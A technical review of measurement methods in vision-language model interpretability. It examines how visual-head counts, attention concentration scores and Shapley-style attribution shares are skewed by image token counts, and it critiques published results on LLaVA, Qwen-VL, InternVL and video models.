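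Compression methods can use head scores without counting visual heads. Wang and colleagues divide a limited memory for past keys and values among heads. Each head gets a small fixed allowance, and most of the rest is divided in proportion to the visual scores. On TextVQA, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B kept its full accuracy with room for 256 tokens per head, although the average input had 2,376 tokens. The low-scoring heads still mattered. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B's score on a text-reading benchmark fell from 0.519 to 0.145 when the evenly shared part of the allowance was cut to zero.

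Sun and colleagues kept full attention in only the top CoRe heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and used sparse attention in the rest. The average score on a video benchmark was 62.8 with 1.7% of heads at full attention, 64.8 with 4.3% and 65.6 with 8.7%, compared with 65.8 for the unmodified model. The scores rise gradually, without a jump that would separate visual heads from the others.

### Same heads, different levels

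Top-k lists can still be used to compare which heads score highest, at least between models that share a language model. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the fifth head of a layer in Llama has no counterpart in Qwen. This alone can explain why Bi and colleagues found correlations below 0.1 between models from different families but above 0.8 within a family.

Park and colleagues compared pairs of models that share a language model but differ in image encoder and training. In their published lists of 20 heads for RefCOCO, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have 18 heads in common, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have 15.

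This fits poorly with Sun and colleagues' account of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. On a set of documents, they found high CoRe scores in a few heads of Qwen3-VL but in heads throughout InternVL3.5. They attribute the difference partly to InternVL3.5's "massive" image encoder, although the encoder in the 8-billion-parameter version has only 300 million parameters, according to Park and colleagues. They do not control for the number of image tokens, which can differ considerably for the same page because InternVL3.5 cuts the page into tiles and Qwen3-VL does not.

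If the heads rank similarly but their overall scores differ, a difference in token count is a plausible cause, because it shifts all heads' scores in the same direction. The comparison is loose, since one study used photographs and the other documents. Still, it is premature to attribute the density of a map of visual heads to architecture before ruling out token count.

The ranking also depends on the query position at which researchers measure attention. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) listed the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B under 12 versions of a region score. Two random halves of the same data gave lists with 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the source of the pictures left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the query position left 49. Two papers that measure one model's visual heads from different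 positions may therefore have only about half of them in common.

### The case of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6

These problems combine in the study by Bi and colleagues. Six of its nine models give every image 576 tokens: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and four versions of ViP-LLaVA, a variant that takes features from several depths of the image encoder. The other three are LLaVA-1.6 models, which use up to four times as many tokens by the paper's count. They ran the counting questions in six versions. The picture came with or without a coloured box around the relevant region, and the question asked about "objects", a named object such as people, or a vague category such as "beings".

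Drawing a box changed the attention patterns very little. Naming the object made some additional heads attend to the image. The largest change was between model versions. In the 7-billion-parameter models, almost all heads gave more attention to the image in LLaVA-1.6 than in LLaVA-1.5. Bi and colleagues describe this as an enhanced visual focus, but they attribute it partly to the increase to about 1,500 image tokens.

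The token count deserves more weight as an explanation. If attention scores stay the same, going from 576 to 1,500 image tokens multiplies the odds of attending to image rather than text by 2.6 in every head, so the image's share of attention cannot fall in any head. An increase in almost all heads is therefore what we would expect from the larger count. A learned change in how the model uses images would more likely raise the share in some heads and lower it in others.

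The larger models complicate this explanation. LLaVA-1.6-13B gets as many extra tokens as the 7B version, but its increase in image attention was less evident. Its heads must have offset part of the effect, so unchanged scores can't be assumed for the 7B model either. The two 7B versions allow a direct test because both start from the same language model, Vicuna, and their heads correspond one to one. If token count alone explains the increase, the log-odds of image attention should rise by the same amount in every head, which is 0.96 for 1,500 tokens and 1.61 for 2,880. If a head's log-odds change by a different amount, its scores have changed.

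Bi and colleagues also removed heads to see how much accuracy the models lost. They divided the layers into thirds and removed either the 20 highest-scoring heads or 20 random ones from one third at a time. The losses below are in percentage points on the MMBench, POPE and Q-Bench benchmarks.

| Heads removed | LLaVA-1.6-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20, early layers | 27.9, 29.7, 19.7 | 24.4, 28.2, 20.9 |
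| Top 20, middle layers | 11.0, 10.6, 11.6 | 11.9, 15.3, 10.4 |
| Top 20, late layers | 4.4, 1.4, 0.3 | 6.6, 7.2, 5.1 |
| Random 20, early layers | 3.2, 2.3, 1.8 | 3.3, 4.0, 3.3 |

The top heads matter far more than random ones, so the score does identify heads that the models depend on. But although LLaVA-1.6 pays more attention to the image than LLaVA-1.5, it does not clearly depend more on its top heads. Removing them causes similar losses in the early layers of both models, and a smaller loss for LLaVA-1.6 in the late layers. Since the experiment removes 20 heads from each model, it can't show whether one has more heads that matter.

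A second table, which varies the number of heads removed from the early layers, could show this, but its figures are unreliable. It gives LLaVA-1.6 baselines of 75.44, 85.27 and 63.73. The first table gives 75.44, 85.27 and 63.37 for LLaVA-1.5, so one of the two may have its columns swapped. A swap would not explain why, within the second table, removing the top 10 heads lowers LLaVA-1.6's score by exactly the same amount as removing 50 lower-ranked heads, both on POPE (16.07 points) and on Q-Bench (1.23 points). More such pairs appear further down the table, which suggests a copying error.

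Removing many heads also does more than hide the image. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. Without its top 50 early heads, LLaVA-1.6 scores about 10%, so it must have stopped giving usable answers to most questions, which losing the image alone would not cause.

### Testing the concentration score

To describe how narrowly a head attends, Bi and colleagues use a concentration score. With $H$ for the entropy of the attention and $N$ for the number of tokens, the intended formula is

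$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln N}$$

The concentration score should run from 0 for perfectly even attention to 1 for attention on a single token. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), which studies image models without a language model, also divides the entropy by $\ln N$. It states that this makes the entropy interpretable regardless of the number of patches, but that is true only at the two ends of the scale.

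Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over a small part of the image and ignores the rest.

| Attention spread evenly over | Share of the image | $C$ | $\ln N - H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 576 tokens | 1.7% | 0.64 | 4.05 |
| 50 of 2,880 tokens | 1.7% | 0.51 | 4.05 |
| 10 of 2,880 tokens | 0.35% | 0.71 | 5.66 |

The first two heads attend to the same area, but the second seems less concentrated because splitting every token into $k$ equal parts adds $\ln k$ to both $H$ and $\ln N$. Their difference stays the same, while $C$, which is that difference divided by $\ln N$, gets smaller. Going from 576 to 2,880 tokens lowers $C$ by a fifth for any head whose pattern of attention over the picture stays the same.

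The difference $\ln N - H$ is therefore the better measure. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attention from an even spread, and $e^{-(\ln N - H)}$ is the effective number of tokens as a share of the image's tokens. For the first two heads, this share is $e^{-4.05}$, or 1.7%. The measure corrects only for refinement, not for the new detail that usually comes with extra tokens.

The printed formula has two further problems. One is that it writes the entropy with "log" and the maximum with "log₂". If "log" means the natural logarithm, as it does in most software, perfectly even attention scores 0.31 instead of 0, and the three heads in the table score 0.75, 0.66 and 0.80. This compresses the scale without changing the order of the heads, but it matters when concentration is used in another formula.

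The formula also does not rescale the attention on the image to sum to 1 before computing entropy. Suppose we apply the natural-logarithm formula to the 576 image tokens alone. A head that spreads 10% of its attention evenly over them has an entropy of 0.87 and scores 0.86 for concentration. One that spreads 50% evenly has an entropy of 3.5 and scores 0.45. Neither head favours any part of the image, so the first scores higher only because it gives the image less attention. *Inducing Spatial Locality* avoids this by rescaling the weights first.

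Bi and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.6-7B is more focused than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Dividing the image into more tokens would by itself lower the score, so it does not explain this finding. The heads in LLaVA-1.6-7B may really attend to a smaller share of the picture, as would happen if a head attended to ten tokens however many the image had.

Their final head score multiplies summed attention by $1 + C \cdot f(l)$, where $f(l)$ shrinks with the layer number $l$. Refinement raises the summed attention but lowers the other factor, so the net effect varies from head to head. The layer term also boosts early heads by design, so a count of top heads per layer would partly reflect that choice. The removal experiment is less affected because it ranks heads separately within each third.

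An experiment by Wang and Li suggests that the way attention is distributed over an image affects the answer. They spread attention evenly over the image tokens while models learned a task from four examples with pictures. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the same as with no examples, and from 72.9% to 50.6% in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-27B it fell to zero, which looks more like the model breaking down than losing visual detail.

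### What a defensible count needs

Comparing counts of visual heads across models requires a null distribution for each model, which shows the scores its heads would get by chance. One way to build it is to ask about a region of an image, then about something else in the same image, and compare the attention the region receives each time. The region covers the same tokens both times, so the effect of token count largely cancels. Shuffling the pairs of questions and regions many times then gives the null distribution for each head.

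The cut-off can then be a percentile of that distribution. At the 99th percentile, about 8 of 784 heads, 10 of 1,024 or 16 of 1,600 would pass by chance, so the reported count should be the excess over chance. The models should also be tested on the same number of pictures, since with enough data even a trivial preference becomes detectable. Requiring a minimum effect, such as a doubling of attention to the region, helps exclude heads with trivial preferences.

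The third requirement is a causal check, because passing the cut-off shows only where a head attends. Kadir and Sonntag blocked sets of 100 heads from attending to the image while Qwen3-VL-8B answered four-way questions about photographs. They scored each set by the fall in the probability of the correct answer, minus the fall with an unrelated photograph, and compared it with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The two best sets, selected using attention at the question tokens, scored 0.116 and 0.126 and beat all 250 random sets. The 100 heads with the most image attention scored −0.002, no better than random sets. A count based on summed image attention can therefore include mostly heads that the model does not need for the task.

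The number of random sets matters too. A set that beats all 20 random sets has a rank p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, which is too weak when a study tests 12 sets. Kadir and Sonntag therefore used 250 random sets for their strongest results. They also recommend matching the random sets on image attention and testing sets that are likely to cause general damage.

Even a careful causal check does not work on individual heads. When Kadir and Sonntag divided their sets into smaller groups of 9 to 29 heads, they could no longer detect an effect, even in groups drawn from heads that mattered as a set. Other heads can probably take over when only a few are missing. Removing heads in order of their score and reporting the whole curve is more informative. Park and colleagues did this by setting each head's output to zero and measuring accuracy on RefCOCO.

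| Model | All heads | Top 5 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 79.3% | 9.7% | 7.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 50.7% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 83.6% | 64.5% | 32.1% |

A top-20 list gives all four models the same number of visual heads, but the number that must be removed to halve accuracy differs. It is between five and ten in the first three models and between ten and twenty in InternVL3.5-8B. These counts do not depend on a cut-off, and they include only heads whose removal has an effect.

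Counts of visual heads depend on how the heads are ranked. When Park and colleagues removed the top five heads from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 79.3% if they ranked heads by attention from the output, but 56.1% if they ranked them by attention from the prompt. A curve of accuracy against the number of heads removed therefore gives only an upper limit on the smallest number of heads whose removal would do the same damage. The counts also depend on the task. Performance at drawing a box around an object collapses when 20 heads are removed, while performance on Kadir and Sonntag's easier questions barely fell when 20 heads lost access to the image.

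A higher number on such a curve also does not mean that a model relies more on the image. InternVL3.5-8B may spread visual processing over more heads than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, or the ranking may identify its visual heads less well. Both models lose most of their accuracy once enough of these heads are removed.

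## Do attribution scores avoid the problem?

An attribution score assigns part of the input a share of the model's output. This comes closer to measuring how much the model relies on the image than an attention weight does, since an attention weight shows only how much one head draws on a given token. Several attribution methods also have a conservation rule that fixes the total credit for the whole input. But these rules don't fix how the credit is split between image and text, so the split can still depend on the number of image tokens.

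### How the main methods assign credit

Every method below except attention rollout explains a single number, $f$, such as the answer's probability or its logit (the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability).

Gradient times input needs the least computation. It multiplies each token's vector $x_j$ by the gradient of $f$ at that vector:

$$\phi_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

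The gradient measures how fast $f$ changes when the vector changes slightly, so the product is a linear estimate of how much $f$ would fall if the vector shrank to zero. These scores add up to $f$ only in special cases, such as a network of linear layers and ReLU functions without bias terms. If scaling the whole input leaves $f$ unchanged, the scores add up to zero. Because the total isn't fixed, a claim such as "30% of the credit" has no clear meaning.

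Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black picture and blank text, to the real input $x$:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + a(x - x')\bigr)\,da$$

The image and text scores together always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The image scores alone have a fixed total only if the path leaves the text unchanged, in which case that total equals the effect on $f$ of replacing the image with the baseline.

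Relevance propagation starts with $f$ at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$ and receives $a_i w_{ik}$ from each neuron $i$ in the layer below. Then neuron $i$ gets

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'k}} R_k$$

Each layer has the same total relevance as the one above it, apart from what bias terms and small stabilising constants absorb. The method needs no baseline, but needs special rules for operations that are not weighted sums, such as the softmax. A common choice is to treat the attention weights as constants. Credit then passes through a head in proportion to the weighted values $\alpha_j v_j$, so the image's credit depends on the token count in much the same way as summed image attention does.

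Attention rollout does not use $f$. It averages each layer's attention weights over heads to get a matrix $A$, replaces $A$ with $\frac{1}{2}(A + I)$ to account for information that bypasses attention, and multiplies these matrices across layers. Every row of every matrix sums to 1, so the total credit is always 1. If every position attended equally to all positions in each of $L$ layers, the image's total at a text position would be $(1 - 2^{-L}) \cdot M/(M+T)$, which is nearly its token share. In a language model, where positions attend only backwards, each multiplication also moves credit towards the start of the sequence, where the strongest attention sink usually is.

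Shapley values come from game theory. The researcher divides the input into parts, masks them all, and then reveals them one at a time in some order, recording how much $f$ changes at each step. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For $n$ parts, this gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of parts that leave out $j$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are visible. The values add up to the output for the full input minus the output with everything masked. As *llmSHAP* (2025) sets out, the axioms also require equal values for parts that contribute equally to every combination.

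| Method | Total credit for the whole input | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | not fixed in general | output scale |
| Integrated gradients | $f$(input) − $f$(baseline) | output scale, baseline, path |
| Relevance propagation | $f$, minus what bias terms absorb | output scale, propagation rules |
| Attention rollout | 1 | how to average heads, weight on the bypass |
| Shapley values | $f$(all parts) − $f$(no parts) | output scale, mask, division into parts |

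The output scale can change the image's share of the credit even when nothing else differs. Suppose the text raises the log-odds of the answer by 4 and the image raises them by 1, regardless of which is added first. If each modality is treated as a single unit, Shapley values computed from log-odds give the image 20% of the credit. Shapley values computed from probabilities give it 25% if the log-odds are 0 when both modalities are masked, and 13% if they are −3.

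Using a raw logit as the output score has another weakness: if masking part of an image lowers the logits of all possible answers by the same amount, that part still gets a nonzero attribution score, even though the answer probabilities don't change. Using the difference between two answers' logits avoids this.

### Why conservation doesn't fix the image's share

Suppose the output is 1 when the model sees all $M$ image parts and all $T$ text parts, and 0 when any part is missing. Whatever the order, only the last part to appear changes the output. Each part comes last equally often, so each has a Shapley value of $1/(M+T)$, and the image's share is

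$$\frac{M}{M+T}$$

If the parts are tokens, this is exactly the image's token share. With 70 text tokens, that share rises from 31.4% at 32 image tokens to 97.6% at 2,880, just as summed attention does for the indifferent head. If each modality is one part, the image gets one half. The values add up to 1 in every case, so the conservation rule holds.

Gradient methods have the same problem. Let $f$ be the product of $M+T$ numbers, one per part, each going from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the real input. Integrated gradients then gives each part $1/(M+T)$. Gradient times input gives each part 1, so the scores add up to $M+T$ although $f$ is 1. In both cases, the image's share is again $M/(M+T)$.

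More image parts can also lower the image's share if any one of them is enough because they all show the same thing. If the text is a single part, and the output is 1 when the model sees the text and at least one of the $M$ image parts, an image part completes the set only if the text comes first in the order. This happens in one out of every $M+1$ orders.

| What the output needs | 1 image part | 16 image parts | 576 image parts |
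|---|---|---|---|
| The text and every image part | 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
| The text and any one image part | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Nothing in particular: image and text each add the same amount | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first two rows, removing the whole picture lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the model relies on the picture completely, however many parts the picture has. The share differs because Shapley values divide the credit for a joint effect among the parts that produce it. Real images contain both kinds of evidence. For example, a model may need every character to read a serial number but only one patch to recognize a blue sky.

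### Signed and absolute sums

A part of the input can count for or against an answer, so its score can be positive or negative. A signed sum lets positive and negative scores cancel, while an absolute sum adds up their sizes.

Suppose one half of a region raises the probability of the answer by 0.05 and the other half lowers it by 0.03, independently of each other. Scored as one part, the region gets 0.02. Splitting it into these halves leaves the signed sum at 0.02 but raises the absolute sum to 0.08. When effects add up, as here, splitting a region never lowers the absolute sum, and raises it whenever the pieces have opposite signs. If the text's parts stay the same, an increase in the image's absolute sum also raises its share of the absolute total.

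A signed sum can be zero even when parts of an image have strong effects, because opposite effects cancel. It can also make shares meaningless. If the image's total is −0.2 and the text's is 0.5, the image's share of the combined total is −67%. These problems are probably why most published scores for comparing modalities use absolute values.

Summing absolute values also makes estimation error look like credit. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ possible combinations, so researchers normally estimate Shapley values from a sample. Suppose the image has no effect, but the estimate for each part has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.002. The average absolute error is 0.0016, so the absolute sum is about 0.03 over 16 parts and 0.92 over 576 parts. The largest possible change in a probability is 1.

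The problem is much smaller for the signed sum. If the errors are independent, its typical error is 0.008 for 16 parts and 0.048 for 576. Some sampling methods reduce the error further. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), a study of speech recognition from sound and video, reveals the parts of the input in randomly sampled orders. In each order, the changes in the model's output add up exactly to the difference between its outputs for the full and empty input, so the signed total for the whole input has no sampling error.

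Assuming an error of 0.002 at both part counts is a simplification, because small patches usually change the output less than large ones, so their estimates may vary less. If the error per part were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parts, the absolute sum would grow from 0.03 to 0.15 instead of 0.92. Averaging over many pictures doesn't remove this inflation, because absolute values are never negative and so can't cancel. If noise dominated and had the same size in every part, the image's share would again tend towards $M/(M+T)$.

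### MM-SHAP and its version for decoders

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) introduced a Shapley score that others have since adapted for music and video. It divides the sum of the absolute Shapley values for the image parts by the same sum for all parts of the input. They wanted a score that does not depend on accuracy, since a model can use the image and still answer wrongly.

They hid parts of the picture by setting the pixels to zero before the image encoder saw them, which prevents the encoder from spreading a hidden patch's content into neighbouring vectors. They matched the number of patches to the length of the text, using more and smaller patches for longer text. Most pictures had 16 patches, regardless of how many image tokens the model used. The score therefore depends on the length of the text but not directly on the model's image token count.

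The models predate the current generation and were mostly used to judge whether a sentence matched a picture. On correct captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the text's share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and 63.4% for a version of ALBEF. The captions and the rule for choosing patches were the same for all three, so differences in the number of parts are unlikely to explain so wide a range. LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8% when the captions were chosen at random, so a model's score also depends on the kind of example.

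Parcalabescu and Frank argue that sampling error matters little for averages over a dataset because the fluctuations cancel out. Fluctuations do cancel out in signed values, but not in absolute ones. With similar numbers of parts in both modalities, pure noise would produce a share near 50%, the same as a perfectly balanced model. CLIP's 50.3% is therefore harder to interpret than the scores of the other two models. Repeating the measurement with many more samples would show whether CLIP's score stays the same.

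Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the score to models that generate text. They chose patches by the same rule, even for the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which have many more image tokens. Because the prompts were longer, most pictures now had 36 patches. The table gives the text's share on 100 questions from VQA, a set of open questions about photographs, first for the model's answer and then for its later explanation.

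| Model | Text's share, answer | Text's share, explanation |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% |

BakLLaVA combines the design of LLaVA-1.5 with Mistral-7B, the language model that LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral also uses. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral has far more image tokens, but the image's share of the credit for the answer was 3%, compared with 13% in BakLLaVA. If extra tokens raised this score as they tend to raise summed attention, we would expect LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral to have the higher score. The two LLaVA-NeXT models process images in the same way but differ by eight points, so the language model and its training probably matter more here than the token count.

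The study also concludes that these models are much more text-centred than the earlier ones, but this is less certain because the number of patches, the task and the output all changed. Generative models also need instructions about how to answer. Hiding those instructions can lower the probability of an answer whatever the picture shows, which raises the text's attribution score.

For longer outputs, the order of the calculation also matters. Parcalabescu and Frank compute signed scores for each output token, average them over the output, and then take absolute values. A patch with a positive score for one word of an explanation and an equal negative score for another therefore gets no credit. Scores can't cancel this way in a one-word answer. The lower text share in explanations may reflect greater use of the image, as they conclude, but it could also arise because text scores cancel more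 than image scores over a long output.

One of their comparisons appears to use the wrong column of a table. They write that the text's share rises on the balanced version of GQA, and give 90%, 96% and 90% for the first three models, but their table lists these figures under ordinary GQA. The figures for the balanced version are 86%, 96% and 89%, so the text's share falls slightly in the first and third models and stays the same in the second.

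Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied the score to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about music. They divided each recording into as many windows as the question had text tokens, and took absolute values for each output token before adding them up. The audio's share was 23% in Qwen-Audio and 50% in MU-LLaMA. In MU-LLaMA, negative scores were as strong as positive ones, and strong scores were spread throughout the recording even when the answer depended on a single sound. The model answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its 50% audio share could mean that it used sound and text equally, but largely random effects would also give about 50% when the audio and text have equal numbers of parts.

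When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the recordings instead, the audio's share rose to 73%. They used the same number of audio windows as in the multiple-choice test, but the text in that test included a worked example, and a request for a description is normally much shorter. The windows therefore probably far outnumbered the text tokens. The model may well have used the sound more because the task changed, but part of the rise could come just from having more audio windows relative to text tokens.

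### Whole frames as units

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, made each video frame one part, however many tokens a model uses for it, and each word, number or punctuation mark another. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions and computed two scores from the absolute Shapley values. Modality Contribution is the sum for a modality divided by the sum for all parts. Per-Feature Contribution starts from the mean per part:

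$$\text{PFC}_V = \frac{m_V}{m_V + m_Q + m_A}$$

where $m_V$, $m_Q$ and $m_A$ are the mean absolute values for a frame, a part of the question and a part of the answer options. Pollard and Wray added this score because a modality with very many parts can get a large sum from many small values. It plays the same role as attention per token.

The table shows their results on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of three-minute first-person videos. The third column gives the frames' estimated share of all parts, based on an average text length of about 24 words for the question and 109 for the options.

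| Model | Frames | Frames' share of parts | Summed score: video, question, options | Per-feature score: video, question, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 7% | 0.09, 0.33, 0.58 | 0.31, 0.46, 0.23 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 7% | 0.20, 0.36, 0.44 | 0.51, 0.36, 0.13 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 0.11, 0.18, 0.71 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 32% | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.48 |
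| LongVA | 128 | 49% | 0.12, 0.13, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.36, 0.57 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 58% | 0.30, 0.14, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.40, 0.46 |

VideoLLaMA3 has the highest summed score for video but the second-lowest per-feature score. FrozenBiLM ranks last on the summed score and second on the per-feature score. The three models with the fewest frames have the three highest per-feature scores for video. But the summed score depends on more than the number of frames, since LongVA, with 128 frames, scores only slightly higher than VideoLLaMA2, with 16.

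Pollard and Wray conclude from the low scores per frame that models make too little use of video, but those scores are weak evidence for this. At 180 frames, a three-minute video has one frame per second, and neighbouring frames often show almost the same thing. If any one of several frames is enough to answer the question, each gets a small Shapley value even when the model cannot answer without the video.

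When Pollard and Wray hid the whole video, LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 both lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, although VideoLLaMA3's summed score for video was twice as high. InternVideo, which had by far the highest per-feature score, lost 14 points. With 50 questions, these accuracy losses are uncertain, but neither score reliably ranks the models by how much their accuracy depends on the video.

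Sampling error is also likely to differ between these models. Pollard and Wray used 5,000 combinations of parts for every model, after checking the error on FrozenBiLM, which uses 10 frames. For an average question, that gives about 35 combinations per part for FrozenBiLM but only 16 for VideoLLaMA3. In one VideoLLaMA3 example, nearly identical frames had very different values, which could be a sign of noise. But hiding only the frames with negative values, about 35% of the frames, raised VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 12 points, so the values are not all noise.

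The attribution analysis used the raw logit of the correct option as the output. Repeating it with the logits of the wrong options gave the video a similar summed score. For VideoLLaMA3, the score was 0.37 with the wrong options and 0.30 with the correct one. Some frames may therefore raise or lower the logits of all the options together, which would count toward the video's score without affecting which option the model chooses. Using the difference between the correct logit and the average wrong logit as the output would show how much of the video's score remains once these shared effects are removed.

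### Which units allow a comparison?

To compare models with different token counts, researchers need image regions that do not depend on how each model divides the image. They can use a common pixel grid, the objects in the image, or the whole image.

A common grid divides the picture into the same regions for every model before encoding. An 8 by 8 grid, for example, gives every model 64 image parts and shows which regions matter. MM-SHAP uses a similar grid, but it changes with the prompt. Unlike a grid laid over attention weights, a common grid also works for BLIP-2, because the masking happens in the picture itself.

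Researchers still have to choose the size of the regions. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), Gu, Wang and colleagues searched for small sets of regions that support an answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They point out that fine regions can break up evidence that would be more stable in larger ones, while coarse regions can merge an object with its background. Anyone comparing models should therefore use several grids and check whether the ranking stays the same.

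Even on the same grid, a higher share does not necessarily mean that a model relies more on the image. In the earlier table with 16 image parts, the image gets 94% of the credit for a model that needs every part and 6% for one that needs only one part, no matter which, although both models would fail without the image.

Objects are more natural units than squares. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) used a segmentation model to find the objects in a picture, hid different combinations of them, and measured how similar each new response was to the original. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. When a question was about one object, that object had the highest Shapley value in 67% of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Picking the most central object was correct in 37% of cases.

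These results depended on how objects were hidden. For Gemini, the success rate was 67% with a box that spared overlapping objects, 60% with a mask that followed the object's outline and 58% with a plain box. The shape of an outline mask can reveal the hidden object, and a plain box can cover neighbouring objects. Comparisons should therefore use exactly the same masks for every model. Object-level values can then show whether two models use the same objects in a picture. They cannot show the balance between image and text, because Goldshmidt keeps the prompt fixed and does not score it. They are also of little use for pictures without distinct objects, such as a page of text.

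Treating each modality as one part removes the number of image tokens from the calculation. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes this approach, usually with predictive performance as the output. For image and text, it needs only four outputs: with both, with each alone, and with neither. Writing $I$ for the image, $Q$ for the text and $\emptyset$ for neither, the image's Shapley value is

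$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(I,Q) - f(Q)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(I) - f(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

This value is exact, so it has no sampling error. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.9 with both the image and the text, 0.6 with the text alone, and 0.2 with the image alone or with neither. The image's value is then 0.15 and the text's is 0.55. These add up to 0.7, which is 0.9 − 0.2, so the image's share is 0.15/0.7, or about 21%.

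In this example, removing the image lowers the probability by 0.3, twice the image's Shapley value, because the image helps only in combination with the question. This joint effect is $f(I,Q) - f(I) - f(Q) + f(\emptyset) = 0.3$, and the Shapley value gives each modality half of it. If an output needs both modalities, the image's share is one half whether the model uses fine print or only the picture's overall darkness.

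*Lluna* (2026) reports the joint effects between modalities separately from their Shapley values. Studies of image and text could go further and publish the model's output with both inputs, with each input alone and with neither. Readers could then compute the Shapley value, the joint effect and the drop when the image is removed. The results would still depend on what replaces the missing input. For example, a black picture is still an image, and models may respond to it differently. The output for an image without a question is also hard to interpret in a model built to answer questions, but readers don't need it to compute the drop from $f(I,Q)$ to $f(Q)$.

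## Do these scores agree with what happens when the image is removed or blocked?

The direct way to test an attention or attribution score is to change the image, or the model's access to it, and check whether the output responds as the score predicts. Several groups have run such tests alongside attention measurements, and the results suggest that attention identifies the parts of an image that matter fairly well but identifies the heads that matter poorly. In one test, an attention index pointed in the opposite direction from the effect of removing the image.

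### Ways to take the image away

The simplest tests delete the image or replace it with a grey image, noise or a different photograph, then compare the model's answers. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at naming an object in a photograph fell from 97.9% to 9.6% when the image was removed.

The result depends on what replaces the image. When the image is missing, some models point this out and others guess. Guessing gets a few answers right, so models that guess seem to rely on the image less than models that don't. A grey image can also mislead. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B grey or noisy images with questions such as whether a boy is holding a stick. The model kept only 43% of its original accuracy on these questions, less than it would have kept by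 guessing yes or no at random. It may have treated the blank image as evidence that there was no boy. Swapping in a different photograph with a different right answer avoids both problems, because the researcher can count how often the model's answer changes to match the new photograph.

Other tests keep the input unchanged and intervene inside the model. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) applies one of these, attention knockout, to vision-language models. Attention knockout stops one group of positions from attending to another, for example the question from attending to the image, by adding $-\infty$ to the corresponding attention scores before the softmax so that their weights become zero.

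The remaining weights then grow until they sum to 1 again, by an amount that depends on the number of image tokens. If a head gives the image a share $A$ of its attention, blocking the image multiplies every text weight by $1/(1-A)$. For the indifferent head with 70 text tokens, that factor is 9 at 576 image tokens and 42 at 2,880. The same knockout therefore changes the head's text weights much more in the model with more image tokens.

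Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, use mean ablation instead. They compute the average keys and values of the image tokens over 100 photographs and substitute them for the real ones:

$$K_{\text{img}} \leftarrow \bar{K}_{\text{img}}, \qquad V_{\text{img}} \leftarrow \bar{V}_{\text{img}}$$

The head can still attend to image tokens, but those tokens are the same whatever the picture shows. Kim and colleagues say this preserves the natural distribution of attention, but it does so only roughly. An averaged key gives the average of the 100 scores, and the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. Heads that respond strongly to a few pictures will therefore give the averaged image less attention than they give real ones on average. Averaging also requires every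 picture to have the same number of tokens, so a model with a variable count needs pictures of one fixed size.

### Whole images and single tokens
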